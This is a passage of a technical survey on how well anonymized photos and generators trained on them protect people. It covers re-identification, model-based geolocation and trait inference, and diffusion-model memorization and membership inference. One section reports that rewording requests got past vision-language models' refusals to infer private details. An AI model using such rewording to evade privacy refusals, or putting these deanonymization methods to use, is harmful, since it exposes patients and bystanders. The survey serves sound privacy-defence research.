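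Edges do not account for all of the identifications, since with all reference photos the network still identified 21.7 percent of people when the generator had received only the silhouette. The silhouette includes the outline of the hair and shoulders, and the method leaves the background unchanged. Having more reference photos makes it more likely that one comes from the same event as the redrawn photo. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the outline from that of the background.

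### Limits of the attack

The difference between 0.14 and 69.7 percent exaggerates how much the attacker gained by training. Kupyn and Rupprecht used everyday photographs, many with small faces, and counted a match only if the similarity passed a threshold. Lorenz and colleagues used portraits and took the top-ranked person as the match, however weak the similarity, and they don't report how well ordinary ArcFace does on the same redrawn portraits. The edge drawings give a cleaner measure of the benefit of training on the anonymizer's output, because only the training images changed.

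The gallery was also closed, meaning the right person was always in it. Someone searching social media for the waiting-room patient would not know whether she has a profile there. With one reference photo, about three quarters of the top-ranked answers were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues do not report whether the similarity score would help an attacker recognize the correct ones.

Celebrities are also unusual targets because they often have professional make-up and hair. Patients' profile pictures would probably vary more, which would make matching harder. The attack covers only one anonymizer, which follows the original's contours unusually closely because it was built to keep annotations valid.

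### The trade-off between detail and identifiability

An anonymizer can also preserve a person's features without edge or depth maps. In *Examining StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method*, Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh (2022) measured how identifiable a face becomes as the anonymizer keeps more of it. They combined the first layers of a real face's StyleGAN2 latent code with the remaining layers of a generated face's code, and varied how many layers came from the real face.

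Their attacker had other photos of the same 200 celebrities and knew how many layers the anonymizer kept. The attacker mixed these photos with generated faces, computed FaceNet embeddings and trained a classifier on them. The test used new photos and new generated faces, and guessing would have been right 0.5 percent of the time. The table also shows how well the mixed faces preserved attributes, according to the commercial service Face++:

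| Layers from the real face | Person identified | Same gender | Same emotion | Average age difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 47% | 51% | 19 years |
| 3 | 6.0% | 60% | 62% | 17 years |
| 4 | 18.6% | 88% | 73% | 16 years |
| 5 | 34.2% | 94% | 77% | 13 years |
| 6 | 63.4% | 96% | 80% | 10 years |
| 7 | 88.6% | 96% | 82% | 7 years |
| 9 | 99.3% | 98% | 84% | 5 years |

Each additional layer made the face more useful and easier to identify, but at different rates. With four layers, the anonymizer achieved two thirds of the total improvement in preserving emotion, while the attacker identified fewer than one person in five. Going from four layers to six added seven percentage points for emotion and more than tripled the identification rate. Age preservation improved more slowly, and most of the improvement came with layers that also made people much easier to identify. A clinic that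 needs only expressions could therefore use fewer layers, but one that also needs accurate ages would have to accept a much higher risk of identification.

Even with four layers, attackers did 37 times better than guessing. Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh recommend four or five layers, partly because attackers who did not know the number of layers identified only 15 to 20 percent of people. But attackers could easily learn that number if many people use the same software with the same settings. The results also do not transfer directly to FALCO, which copies a different set of layers.

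Keeping identifying details does not always make the images more useful. In the same study, a classifier trained on anonymized photos identified 30.1 percent of people when DeepPrivacy was used and 31.2 percent when CIAGAN was used. These rates are close to the rate for five layers, but DeepPrivacy preserved the emotion in only 60 percent of photos and CIAGAN in 52 percent, compared with 77 percent for five layers. Both systems leave the area around the face unchanged, which can help identify a person but does not show an expression.

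### Methods that keep labels but not geometry

The attack by Lorenz and colleagues depends on geometry, so it should not work on a system that passes on only labels such as "smiling". A generator that receives only the words "smiling woman of about sixty" has no information about the patient's nose. By the data processing inequality, the new face can reveal no more about her than the labels do. If the system distinguishes eight age groups, two sexes, seven races and seven emotions, there are 784 possible descriptions, and the face can carry at most log₂ 784 = 9.6 bits of information about her. The emotion usually differs between photos of the same person, so it hardly helps to match them, and without it the limit is 6.8 bits.

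That is well below the 11.7 bits needed to pick out one person in a gallery of 3,421, but above the 4.3 bits needed to pick out one in 20. If the patient was the only woman of about sixty with an appointment that afternoon, three correct labels and the appointment list could identify her.

Most face replacement systems pass on more than attribute labels, such as landmarks or noise recorded from the original photo. Landmarks work like a sparse edge map, so a system that uses them probably leaks less than one that follows every contour, but more than one that uses labels alone. The only way to determine how much less is to train an attacker on each system's output.

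Tests with ordinary recognition software cannot answer this question. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also redraws whole people, and tests the result with OSNet, which recognizes people by their whole appearance. In one example, a slight change of colour was enough to make OSNet fail. A program this sensitive to colour may fail to match two images even if the person's shape is unchanged.

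Guo and colleagues later trained a network to attack four methods that, like cloaking, leave a face recognizable to friends. They used 2,048 photos of 1,024 people for training. When either the search photo or the gallery was protected, the network ranked the right person first for 48.4 to 89.6 percent of photos, depending on the method. These rates do not apply to face replacement, which does not try to keep people recognizable. But Guo and colleagues base their attack on a more general result. Calmon and colleagues showed in 2015 that perfect privacy is possible only if the useful information can be separated from the private information.

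This separation is difficult for the clinic because a strained expression consists of small changes in the shape of the face. The clinic could pass on only the label "distressed" and let the generator draw the rest. This would hide the shape of the patient's face, but the expression would come from the generator's training data, so the clinic's model would no longer learn what distress looks like in real patients.

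## What large models infer from clothing, bodies and surroundings

Even if the clinic kept only the label "distressed" from the patient's face, the waiting-room photo would still show her jacket, her build and the room. Premise 2 has to hold for these details too.

A model can do four different things with this material, and each requires something different from the attacker:

| Achievement | In the waiting-room photo | What the attacker needs besides the photo |
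|---|---|---|
| Inferring a trait | The patient's likely income or occupation | Only a model |
| Locating the photo | The town, or the clinic itself | A model, sometimes with web search |
| Matching two photos | The same woman in someone else's picture | The other picture |
| Naming the person | Her name | A source that connects a name to any of the above |

### Recognizing people whose heads are hidden

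Software could recognize people without their faces before vision-language models existed. Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, used photo albums from the website Flickr. Their system learned from about ten tagged photos per person, using the head, the body and the whole scene. It then had to decide which of about 600 people appeared in each untagged photo:

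| | Tagged photos from the same event | Tagged photos from other days |
|---|---|---|
| Heads visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All heads hidden | 71.3% | 23.9% |

Hiding people's heads reduced accuracy only modestly when the photos came from one event, because each person's clothes and surroundings stayed the same. When the photos came from different days, hiding heads cut accuracy by more than half. Even then, the system did 12 times better than always choosing the person with the most photos.

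The system also compared untagged photos with each other. In a preliminary test across different days, Oh and colleagues blacked out a person's head in one photo and left their other photos unchanged. Accuracy rose from 15 to 39 percent when the system could use those other photos. They advise people to avoid having tagged photos from the same event, which protects them better than blacking out their head in every photo.

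In this experiment, the system matched photos of the same person, but it identified by name only people whose tagged photos it already had. If the patient's daughter had posted a tagged picture from the same afternoon, the system could use the jacket to connect it to the clinic's photo. A holiday picture from the previous summer would be much less useful.

### Inferring traits from a room

Vision-language models can infer traits without tagged photos. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, cite an accuracy of 76.4 percent for inferring private attributes from images that show no people. The figure comes from *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* by Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), who collected pictures from the discussion site Reddit and labelled what each revealed about its poster,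 such as age, income, education and place of residence. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4V recognized a football team's logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin.

GPT-4V was right for 77.6 percent of all 554 labels and for 76.4 percent of the 500 labels from pictures in which no part of the person was visible. Its accuracy on the full set ranged from 46 percent for income to 94.5 percent for sex.

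The average overstates how precise the model was, because Tömekçe and colleagues counted a location as correct if the country was right. At the level of a city or state, GPT-4V correctly identified the place of residence in 58.4 percent of cases and the place where the picture was taken in 34.8 percent. They also kept only labels that they could infer from the picture themselves and that the person's comments did not contradict. The result therefore shows that GPT-4V usually matched careful human investigators on pictures that contained clues, not that three quarters of all rooms reveal their occupants' traits.

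Labelling the pictures took the researchers about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400, while GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12. At that price, an attacker could examine every photo in a large collection.

Several photos of a person can reveal more than a single photo. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combines details within and across a person's pictures to infer traits such as health conditions and psychological characteristics, and reports a significant gain in accuracy. A clinic that films a patient for days would supply many such pictures. Both this study and Tömekçe's showed that traits can be inferred from images, and Tömekçe's also showed some ability to tell where photos were taken, but neither study identified anyone by name.

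### Locating a photo

Aufschläger and colleagues also cite results for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It identified the metropolitan area with 99 percent accuracy and had a median error of 5.46 km, or 1.09 km with tools. These results come from two different tests in *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

The first test used DoxBench, a set of 500 photos that the researchers took with iPhones in six parts of California. It includes staged selfies and pictures of the outside of private homes. o3 gave a usable address for 80.8 percent of the photos when asked where they were taken. The 99 percent figure covers only these answers, after the researchers removed outliers, and only photos from California.

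Accuracy was much lower at the scale of a few streets. California law treats a location as precise if it places someone within a radius of 564 metres. By that standard, o3 precisely located 14.7 percent of the photos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7 percent, and people without special training located 6.0 percent.

Luo and colleagues also express the result in bits, the unit used above for facial traits. If a model answers for a share v of the photos, with a median error d₅₀ and a mean error d̄, it reveals

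G = h(v) + v · log₂( A / (π · d₅₀ · d̄) )

bits per photo, where A is the Earth's land area and h(v) the uncertainty about whether the model will answer. They multiply the result by 100 for easier comparison. Without that factor, o3 scores 16.3 bits and the untrained people 13.1. These are bits about a place, and the formula assumes that every square kilometre of land is equally likely. Knowing only that a photo comes from California is already worth about eight bits by this measure. People are concentrated in cities, so the same answer rules out a smaller share of people than of land.

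The 1.09 km figure comes from a second test, which used 50 Google Street View images from across the United States, all showing people with blurred faces. Despite the blurring, o3 placed 34 percent of the images within 564 metres when it could search the web and zoom in, compared with 16 percent without these tools.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more varied set of 525 outdoor photos from around the world. The set excluded famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of the photos within 1 km of their true location and 58.5 percent within 25 km, for less than 20 cents per photo. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17.0 percent within 1 km and 48.4 percent within 25 km. Both are the cheaper models of their families, so a well-equipped attacker could probably do better.

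Shi and colleagues also examined which details the models used. Gemini used signs in 69 percent of the photos it located to within 1 km. Vegetation, climate and terrain mostly helped the models identify the region, so a small object such as a sign can matter more than the rest of the background.

Both studies showed that models can infer where a photo was taken, but not that they can identify who is in it. They also offer little evidence about waiting rooms, because Shi's photos were all taken outdoors and Luo's team left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons. A waiting room has no skyline or vegetation, but it may have posters, forms and a view from the window. In one of Tömekçe's examples, GPT-4V selected a document in a kitchen to be enlarged, then recognized it as a Colorado tax form.

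### Matching bodies and clothes

Vision-language models are now contributing to the older research field of matching pedestrians between cameras. In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) used one to describe each pedestrian as a set of objects, attributes and relations, for example a bag and its colour. A second network combined the description with an ordinary image embedding. This improved matching when the system was trained on pedestrians outside a supermarket and tested on others on a university campus. Such descriptions could also let someone search an image collection in words, without a photo of the target.

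Clothes are less useful for identifying people once they change them. Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, tested this on recordings of 22 people from seven cameras in an office over seven months. Two specialist systems each proposed a list of candidates. When their first choices differed, Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, compared the pictures and reranked the candidates. The right person came first in 64.4 percent of searches, compared with 51.4 percent for the better specialist alone. When the pictures came from different days, the figures were 46.9 and 35.5 percent.

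This is strong evidence that a general model can improve on specialist software, but weaker evidence about anonymized images. The group was small, and faces were visible in many of the pictures. If the clinic replaced the patient's face, the new face might even make the model less likely to find the correct match. A fair test would replace the faces and measure how well the model matched people by their bodies and clothes alone. Both pedestrian studies showed matching, but neither searched for a name.

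### From a match to a name

Naming someone requires a record that contains the name. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes such records for 40 fictional people, each with ten images and a written description. The material includes faces, names, addresses and travel details. In some tasks, a model had to judge whether two images belonged to the same person. Others required several steps, such as linking a face to a place and then that place to an identity.

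Sun and colleagues tested more than 50 models on parts of the benchmark. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored highest on the linking tasks, at 87 percent. A version with about an eighth as many parameters did almost as well, so an attacker would not need a very large model. But the researchers supplied all the evidence, including names, so the results show that models can match people and can name them from a small prepared collection, but not that they can name a stranger.

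The closest example of naming people in the open uses text. Aufschläger and colleagues describe an experiment by Lermen and colleagues in which AI agents linked pseudonymous Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The agents found up to 55 percent of the right profiles, and 90 percent of the links they proposed were correct. The accounts contained people's own writing, which usually gives an agent far more to search for than one photo does.

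None of these experiments got from a face-replaced photo of a stranger to the correct name. The greater danger to the waiting-room patient is an attacker who already has some identifying information. If the attacker worked out the clinic and the afternoon from the picture and had the list of that afternoon's 20 appointments, they would have about 29 of the 33 bits needed to identify her, without using her face. Her build, apparent age and jacket might supply the rest.

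### How reliable refusals are

Some providers train their models to refuse requests to identify people or infer private details. This policy safeguard affects what a given model outputs, but not the information in the released image.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed only 46 percent of the linking tasks, but much of this low score came from refusals rather than lack of ability. It refused 45 percent of the tasks, and its reported accuracy when it did answer was 91 percent. The other two figures imply an accuracy of only 84 percent (46 divided by 55), perhaps because the researchers averaged over tasks in a different way. GPT-5 may also have refused tasks that it would have got wrong.

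Refusals gave uneven protection. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 refused 43 percent of the English tasks and 56 percent of the Chinese ones. Its average refusal rate across both languages rose from 30 percent at low effort to 68 percent at high effort. Qwen3-VL refused about 1 percent of the tasks.

Refusals to describe a person vary just as much. In *VISTA* (2026), four of six models refused at most 2.2 percent of the time for any demographic group. The other two refused far more often, at rates that varied by group. One of them, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused for 49 percent of the Middle Eastern people and 65 percent of the Asian people. The models were asked to describe people, so these figures do not measure how often they would refuse to name someone.

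Asking differently can also get around a refusal. GPT-4V refused 54.5 percent of Tömekçe and colleagues' direct questions, but none after they reworded the request. Luo and colleagues likewise obtained locations for most of the photos for which four models had at first given no usable answer. Providers may have since fixed these problems, but they have much less control over open models, which anyone can download and run. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) cites earlier work in which many open models failed to refuse privacy-sensitive questions and often disclosed personal data.

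A refusal may stop a curious neighbour who tries only one chatbot. It does not support premise 2, because the clinic cannot choose which model an attacker uses, and copies of its photos will still exist when better models appear.

### Altering the rest of the picture

Context-aware anonymization changes the image itself. The system that Aufschläger and colleagues built for street scenes works in two phases:

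1. Software finds every person. A vision-language model describes the pose, build, viewing angle and activity, but picks new clothing colours at random. A diffusion model then redraws the whole person from this description and a drawing of the pose. Other software blurs licence plates.
2. Three AI agents deal with less obvious identifiers. One searches the image for them and considers the context, such as whether an object is on private or public property. Another replaces what the first has found, and the third coordinates the work. The first agent then checks the result, and they repeat the process up to three times.

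In a test on photos of 700 pedestrians, the system reduced how often matching software ranked the right person first, from 62.4 to 16.9 percent of searches. This is a large improvement, but it is still more than 100 times the rate expected from random guessing, about 0.14 percent. Build and pose, which the system deliberately keeps, may account for some of the remaining matches.

The system causes little visible damage to street scenes. On Cityscapes, it scored 9.1 on Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of altered images differs from the originals (0 means no measurable difference). Aufschläger and colleagues report that this is much better than earlier methods and that the images remain useful for training models to outline objects.

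Part of this usefulness comes from leaving some clues in place. The system deliberately keeps traffic signs because they contain public information and self-driving cars have to recognize them. But signs were also the most common clue in the photos that Gemini located precisely. An anonymized street scene can therefore reveal where pedestrians were even if it protects them from matching software.

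Shi and colleagues concentrate on location. Their defence, GeoShift, chooses a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then edits a few details to fit it. They compared it with other defences against GPT-5-mini. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the original, and higher is better:

| Defence | Located within 1 km | Located within 25 km | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% | – |
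| Removing clues | 10.9% | 44.0% | 30.2 dB |
| General AI editing | 9.5% | 33.9% | 15.8 dB |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% | 33.8 dB |

Removing clues did little to prevent the model from identifying the city, presumably because it could use the details that remained. Luo and colleagues found the same when they covered a single distinctive object: o3 sometimes failed to identify the exact building but still identified the city. GeoShift protected the photos better and changed them less, but the edited photos contain false information about the place, which would make them unsuitable for a model that has to learn what real places look like.

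The clinic needs to keep the patient's strained expression. Aufschläger's system would anonymize her clothing but could lose the expression, which is not among the traits it describes to the generator. The clinic could instead use a face replacement system that preserves expressions, change the jacket separately and put a plain backdrop behind the patient. The jacket and the room are probably of little use to a model that learns to detect distress from faces, so removing them should do much less harm than removing signs from a street scene. The picture would still show her build, her posture and whatever facial geometry the expression requires.

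## What a generative model learns from anonymized images

Suppose the clinic keeps its anonymized photos private, trains an image generator on them and publishes only the generator. An outsider can then study the waiting-room patient's jacket, or compare her build with other pictures, only if the generator reproduces those details. Premise 3 is that the generator reveals no more about her than the photos do.

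### What an attacker can learn from a model

A model that has memorized a training image verbatim can output a near-duplicate of it, but a model can also copy only part of an image. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu et al., 2025) compares each generated image with training images as a whole, then by foreground, then by background. It calls the copy verbatim if the whole image matches, and otherwise records which part matches.

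Some attacks reveal only whether a model was trained on certain data. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Vora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes membership inference, which tests whether a particular photo was in the training set, from identity inference, which tests whether any photo of a person was. Someone who has only the patient's holiday pictures would need identity inference, because none of those pictures was in the clinic's collection. Everyone in the collection was a patient, so correctly inferring that she is in it discloses that she was treated there, even if the model never outputs a picture of her.

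### The data-processing argument

The best case for premise 3 is the data processing inequality. Let X be the original photos, X′ the anonymized ones and W the trained model. The chain rule of information theory allows two ways of adding up what X′ and W together reveal about X:

I(X; X′) + I(X; W | X′) = I(X; W) + I(X; X′ | W).

If the developers compute W from X′ and from random numbers unrelated to the patients, then anyone who already has X′ learns nothing more about X from W. The second term on the left is therefore zero, and

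I(X; W) = I(X; X′) − I(X; X′ | W) ≤ I(X; X′).

The subtracted term is the information about the originals that is in the photos but not in the model. No attack can get around this limit, because it applies to the information itself.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained from scratch on blurred animal faces could generate only blurred ones. Its images had a Fréchet inception distance of 149.1 from real pictures, compared with 25.2 for a model trained on sharp faces. To get recognizable animals, the researchers had to continue training on the sharp originals, using a differentially private method that limits the influence of each image.

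The inequality sets an upper limit, but the limit may be high. If the anonymized photos show the patient's real jacket, the model may contain information about it too. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that even Ambient Diffusion, a method that trains only on heavily corrupted pictures, does not resolve memorization. The limit applies to the collection as a whole, so a model trained on days of video could combine details from many frames and reveal more about the patient than any one frame does.

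Publishing a model can also expose people even if it adds no information beyond what is in the training images. The clinic's staff may already be able to see the jacket and the room in the photos, but if a generator reproduces them, everyone who downloads it can see them too.

### Why diffusion models copy their training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and the perfect solution to that task is to copy. With n training images x₁, …, xₙ, the best possible guess at the clean picture behind a noisy picture x is a weighted average of the training images:

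D(x, t) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x − e^(−t) xᵢ‖² / 2Δ_t ).

Here t is the noise level and Δ_t is the variance of the noise. When the noise is high, many training images have similar weights and the guess is a blurry mixture of them. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight moves to the nearest training image, and the process ends with a copy of it. An image that appears ten times in the dataset gets ten times the weight, so more starting points lead to it.

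Real models usually create new pictures because they do not reach this perfect solution. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when copying begins. They trained models on 128 to 32,768 faces from CelebA, reduced to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They counted a generated face as memorized if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

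The models learned to draw good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the collection. They began copying training images after roughly 300 steps per image. Copying would therefore begin after about nine million steps with 30,000 faces, but after only about 90,000 steps with 300 faces, before the model could draw well. These numbers apply to one small model and would be different for a full-size generator. The pattern still suggests that a clinic with a few hundred photos runs a much greater risk of copying than a company with millions.

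Bonnaire and colleagues also tested whether copying starts later in large collections only because the model sees each image less often. Larger collections still delayed copying when the model processed every image at every step. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that larger systems, including Stable Diffusion, also learn to produce new pictures before they start copying, and it recommends stopping training early. The theory remains incomplete. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that researchers have also credited limited model size and network design, and that it is unclear how these explanations interact.

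### How much published generators copy

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) that attackers can recover training pictures from large diffusion models. They generated many images from the captions of pictures that appeared often in the training data, then looked for groups of nearly identical results. At about the same time, Somepalli and colleagues compared generated pictures directly with training pictures, and Webster looked for captions that produced sharp edges after a single denoising step.

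Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, compare these attacks with their own:

| Attack | Prompts | Images per prompt | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 350,000 | 500 | 109 |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Webster | 30,000 | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 | about 100 | 67 |

The numbers do not measure how much of the training data the models memorized, because each team searched where it expected to find copies. Somepalli and colleagues, for example, drew their captions from a subset in which a typical image appeared about 11 times. Most early attacks also relied on resources that an outsider may not have. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that Carlini and colleagues could search the training set and compare several models when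 they recovered 1,280 pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

Yarkoni and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion for memorized templates, pictures that stay the same except for one region, without using captions or training data. They guessed that the model had learned from online shops, where the same photo often appears with different designs printed on the product. They combined 108 product names, such as "unisex t-shirt", with words like "floral" or "blue", and looked for generated pictures that matched outside the printed area. They found at least one memorized template for 43 of the product names and traced many of the templates to photos on the web.

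Some of the photos showed real people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, though a user would reasonably have thought it was synthetic. Earlier attacks had mostly obtained real faces by including the person's name in the prompt. In other results, the model combined a tattoo from one photo with hair from another, which a search for complete copies would miss.

Those experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The same product names also produced memorized material in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, but less of it and usually in altered form. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, no longer reproduced a beach-towel photo but still drew a person in the same distinctive pose. Di and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 on 500 prompts that cause copying in version 1.4 and found no significant memorization. They caution that the newer model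 may have memorized different pictures that nobody yet knows how to prompt for.

Counting copies is difficult even when researchers know which images a model has memorized. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested a statistic meant to count leaked images, using 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion is known to have memorized. The statistic gave a count of 43, but only five of the pictures had a generated counterpart with very similar pixels. The count also kept rising as the researchers generated more images, whereas a true count should level off. On smaller diffusion models, the same statistic was within 16 percent of a direct count.

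Removing memorized material after training only partly works. Di and colleagues found that most methods eliminated over 90 percent of verbatim copies, but copied foregrounds often remained. Yarkoni and colleagues tried a different method on their 43 product names. In a short test, 28 of the names produced a memorized template before the method was applied, and 22 still did afterwards.

### When the background is the real part

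Di and colleagues treat a copied background as less serious than a copied foreground, since the foreground may contain a copyrighted object or an identifiable feature. The reverse may be true for face-replaced photos, because only the face is synthetic and the background is real.

In an experiment close to this situation, Yarkoni and colleagues photographed a coffee mug beside a phone in three places in their laboratory, masked part of each picture and filled the masked area with simple patterns. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results, and the model reproduced the unmasked parts of the pictures exactly. When they repeated the experiment with professional product photos and more realistic designs, the model no longer made exact copies but still reproduced individual objects and blended scenes.

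Replacing faces can create the same kind of training data. If the clinic has 500 frames of one waiting room and puts a different synthetic face in each, a model trained on them would be unlikely to memorize any one face. But it might well memorize the room, which appears in every frame, and the jacket if the same patient appears throughout. Giving each patient a single synthetic face would not prevent the model from memorizing the room either.

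If the generator has memorized the room and the patient's jacket, someone who gets it to reproduce them could match them to another photo of the scene, such as one her daughter posted that afternoon, and see the patient's real face. The data processing inequality would still hold, because the anonymized photo would have allowed the same match, although the clinic never released it.

Face datasets may carry less of this risk. *Model Will Tell* (2024) covered parts of training pictures and used diffusion models trained on faces to restore them. The models restored facial features much better than backgrounds, which often came out blurred. Researchers usually crop such pictures closely, which leaves little background to learn, and that background varies from picture to picture. This is a reason for the clinic to crop its photos to the head before training. Cropping would remove most of the room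 and jacket, which a model that recognizes facial expressions would hardly need.

### Where the originals get in anyway

The data-processing argument requires that nothing else about the patients enters the model. Let B stand for all the other material that developers use, such as a pretrained model, captions or faces that the anonymizer missed. The limit then becomes

I(X; W) ≤ I(X; X′) + I(X; B | X′).

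The last term is what B reveals about the originals beyond what the anonymized photos show. Anonymizing the photos does not reduce it.

A pretrained model is the most likely source, because few clinics could train a generator from nothing. The clinic would probably take a model like Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which has already learned from web photos, and train it further. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, developed a way to test whether such a model connects a name with a face. They generate four pictures from the name, compute their ArcFace embeddings e₁ to e₄ and measure the dispersion

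δ = (1/4) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²,

where ē is the average embedding. If the model knows the person, the four faces look alike and δ is small. If it doesn't, it invents a different face each time. A second measure checks whether the average face resembles the faces that the model draws for other names.

Alper and colleagues tested this on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries and on similar invented names. For the more famous half, the two measures together distinguished real names from invented ones with 90 percent accuracy in SDXL and 78 to 83 percent in three other models. For the least famous tenth, accuracy was close to chance. An ordinary patient's name would therefore probably not make a model generate her face. But the model may still have memorized her, since the people in the T-shirt pictures appeared without anyone entering their names.

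*GenEAva* further trained SDXL on 1,080 photos of real facial expressions and found no identities from those photos among 13,230 generated avatars. It limited training to eight passes over the photos because more led to overfitting. The result suggests that brief training on a small collection need not cause memorization, even with unaltered faces. But the study looked only for people in the 1,080 photos, not for people in the web images used in SDXL's earlier training.

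Identifiable faces also enter the training data when the face detector misses them. Hong and colleagues examined 139 pictures from CommonPool that showed a face and had a caption or visible text giving someone's full name and their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The detector had found no face in 20 of them (14 percent), so these would go into training with a visible face and a name. The curators acknowledge in *DataComp* (2023) that the detector can fail and that distinctive clothing can identify celebrities and athletes even after blurring.

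Captions can undo anonymization even when the software finds every face. In a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries, an automatic tool flagged names in 1.3 million captions, although many were false alarms. If the clinic replaced the patient's face but kept her name in the caption, the model could learn to connect the name with the jacket, the room and the label "distressed". Hong and colleagues also found full names and exact locations in the metadata that cameras and editing programs attach to image files. An image generator does not normally train on this metadata, but a developer might use it to write captions.

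Unaltered duplicates have the same effect as missed faces, and they are hard to find. Yarkoni and colleagues note that duplicate-detection software often fails to flag shop photos that differ only in the printed design. A clinic could likewise overlook a cropped copy of the waiting-room photo in another folder. If the anonymizer processed one version and missed the other, the model would train on the patient's real face and the room where the patient was photographed.

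### Inferring that a person was in the training data

Vora and colleagues base identity inference on the idea that a model restores familiar faces more reliably than unfamiliar ones. Their attack takes several photos of one person, covers random parts, adds noise and lets the model restore them. It then computes

S = exp( −(σ + μ) ),

where μ is the average error of the restored pictures and σ measures how much the error varies from step to step. If S is at least 0.5, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

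With eight photos per person, the attack on latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, was right for 92 percent of people when the model was trained on LFW and 78 percent when it was trained on CelebA. The attack was less accurate against the two other designs. One of those results is doubtful, because the paper describes the attack on a design called DDIM as barely better than guessing but also lists an accuracy of 82 percent. The attack requires full access to the model, which an outsider has only if the developer publishes it. Other kinds of generator may be vulnerable too. *ICAS* (2025) found that membership inference works especially well against models that build a picture from coarse to fine.

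These tests all used real faces. If every training image of the patient showed a synthetic face, the clinic's model should respond to photos of her real face as it would to photos of a stranger, and identity inference should mostly fail. Her hair, clothes and build might still help the inference, particularly with photos taken on the same day as the training images.

Membership inference could be harder to prevent. Someone who had the original waiting-room photo could run it through the same anonymizer and test whether the model was trained on the result. If the anonymizer always produced the same output for the same photo, the result would be the exact training image. An anonymizer that picks a new random face each time would make the test less reliable, but the rest of the image would still match.

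### Faces from the anonymizer's own training data

Face generators learn from photos of real people, and a generator that has memorized some of those photos could replace a patient's face with one that resembles a real third party. Any model trained on the clinic's anonymized photos could then learn that person's face. The data-processing argument does not cover this person, because it concerns only the people in the clinic's original photos.

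Researchers have studied this problem mainly in synthetic datasets for training face recognition software. The usual test computes an embedding for each synthetic face, finds the most similar real face in a reference collection, and counts a leak if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to nine synthetic datasets using five recognition models and showed that it is unreliable.

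One problem was that the recognition models disagreed. When the researchers compared the HyperFace dataset with CelebA, one model classed 0.3 percent of the HyperFace faces as leaks and another classed 97.4 percent. The other problem was what the researchers call phantom leakage. At least 99.9 percent of the images in every synthetic dataset counted as leaks when compared with the real collection CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had never used that collection. The large number of comparisons explains much of this. The threshold allowed false matches in 0.1 percent of comparisons, and CASIA-WebFace has 494,000 images, so a face that belongs to nobody would match about 494 of them by chance.

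Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, takes into account that strangers can look alike. For each synthetic face, they find the similarity to the nearest real face. For each real face, they find the similarity to the nearest face of a different person. Both similarities are averages over the five recognition models. The score is

SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx,

where f_S is the distribution of the synthetic faces' similarities and F_R(x) the share of real faces whose similarity is at most x. In other words, SO is the chance, in percent, that a random synthetic face is closer to some real person than a random real person is to their nearest lookalike. A score of 50 means that the synthetic faces are no closer than natural lookalikes, and anything higher indicates a leak. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compute the score for single images and also for identities, using the average embedding of all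 the images of one person:

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | How the generator used it | SO, images | SO, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Conditioning | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Training and conditioning | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Training and conditioning | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| SynMulti-PIE | FFHQ | Training | 13.3 | 22.0 |

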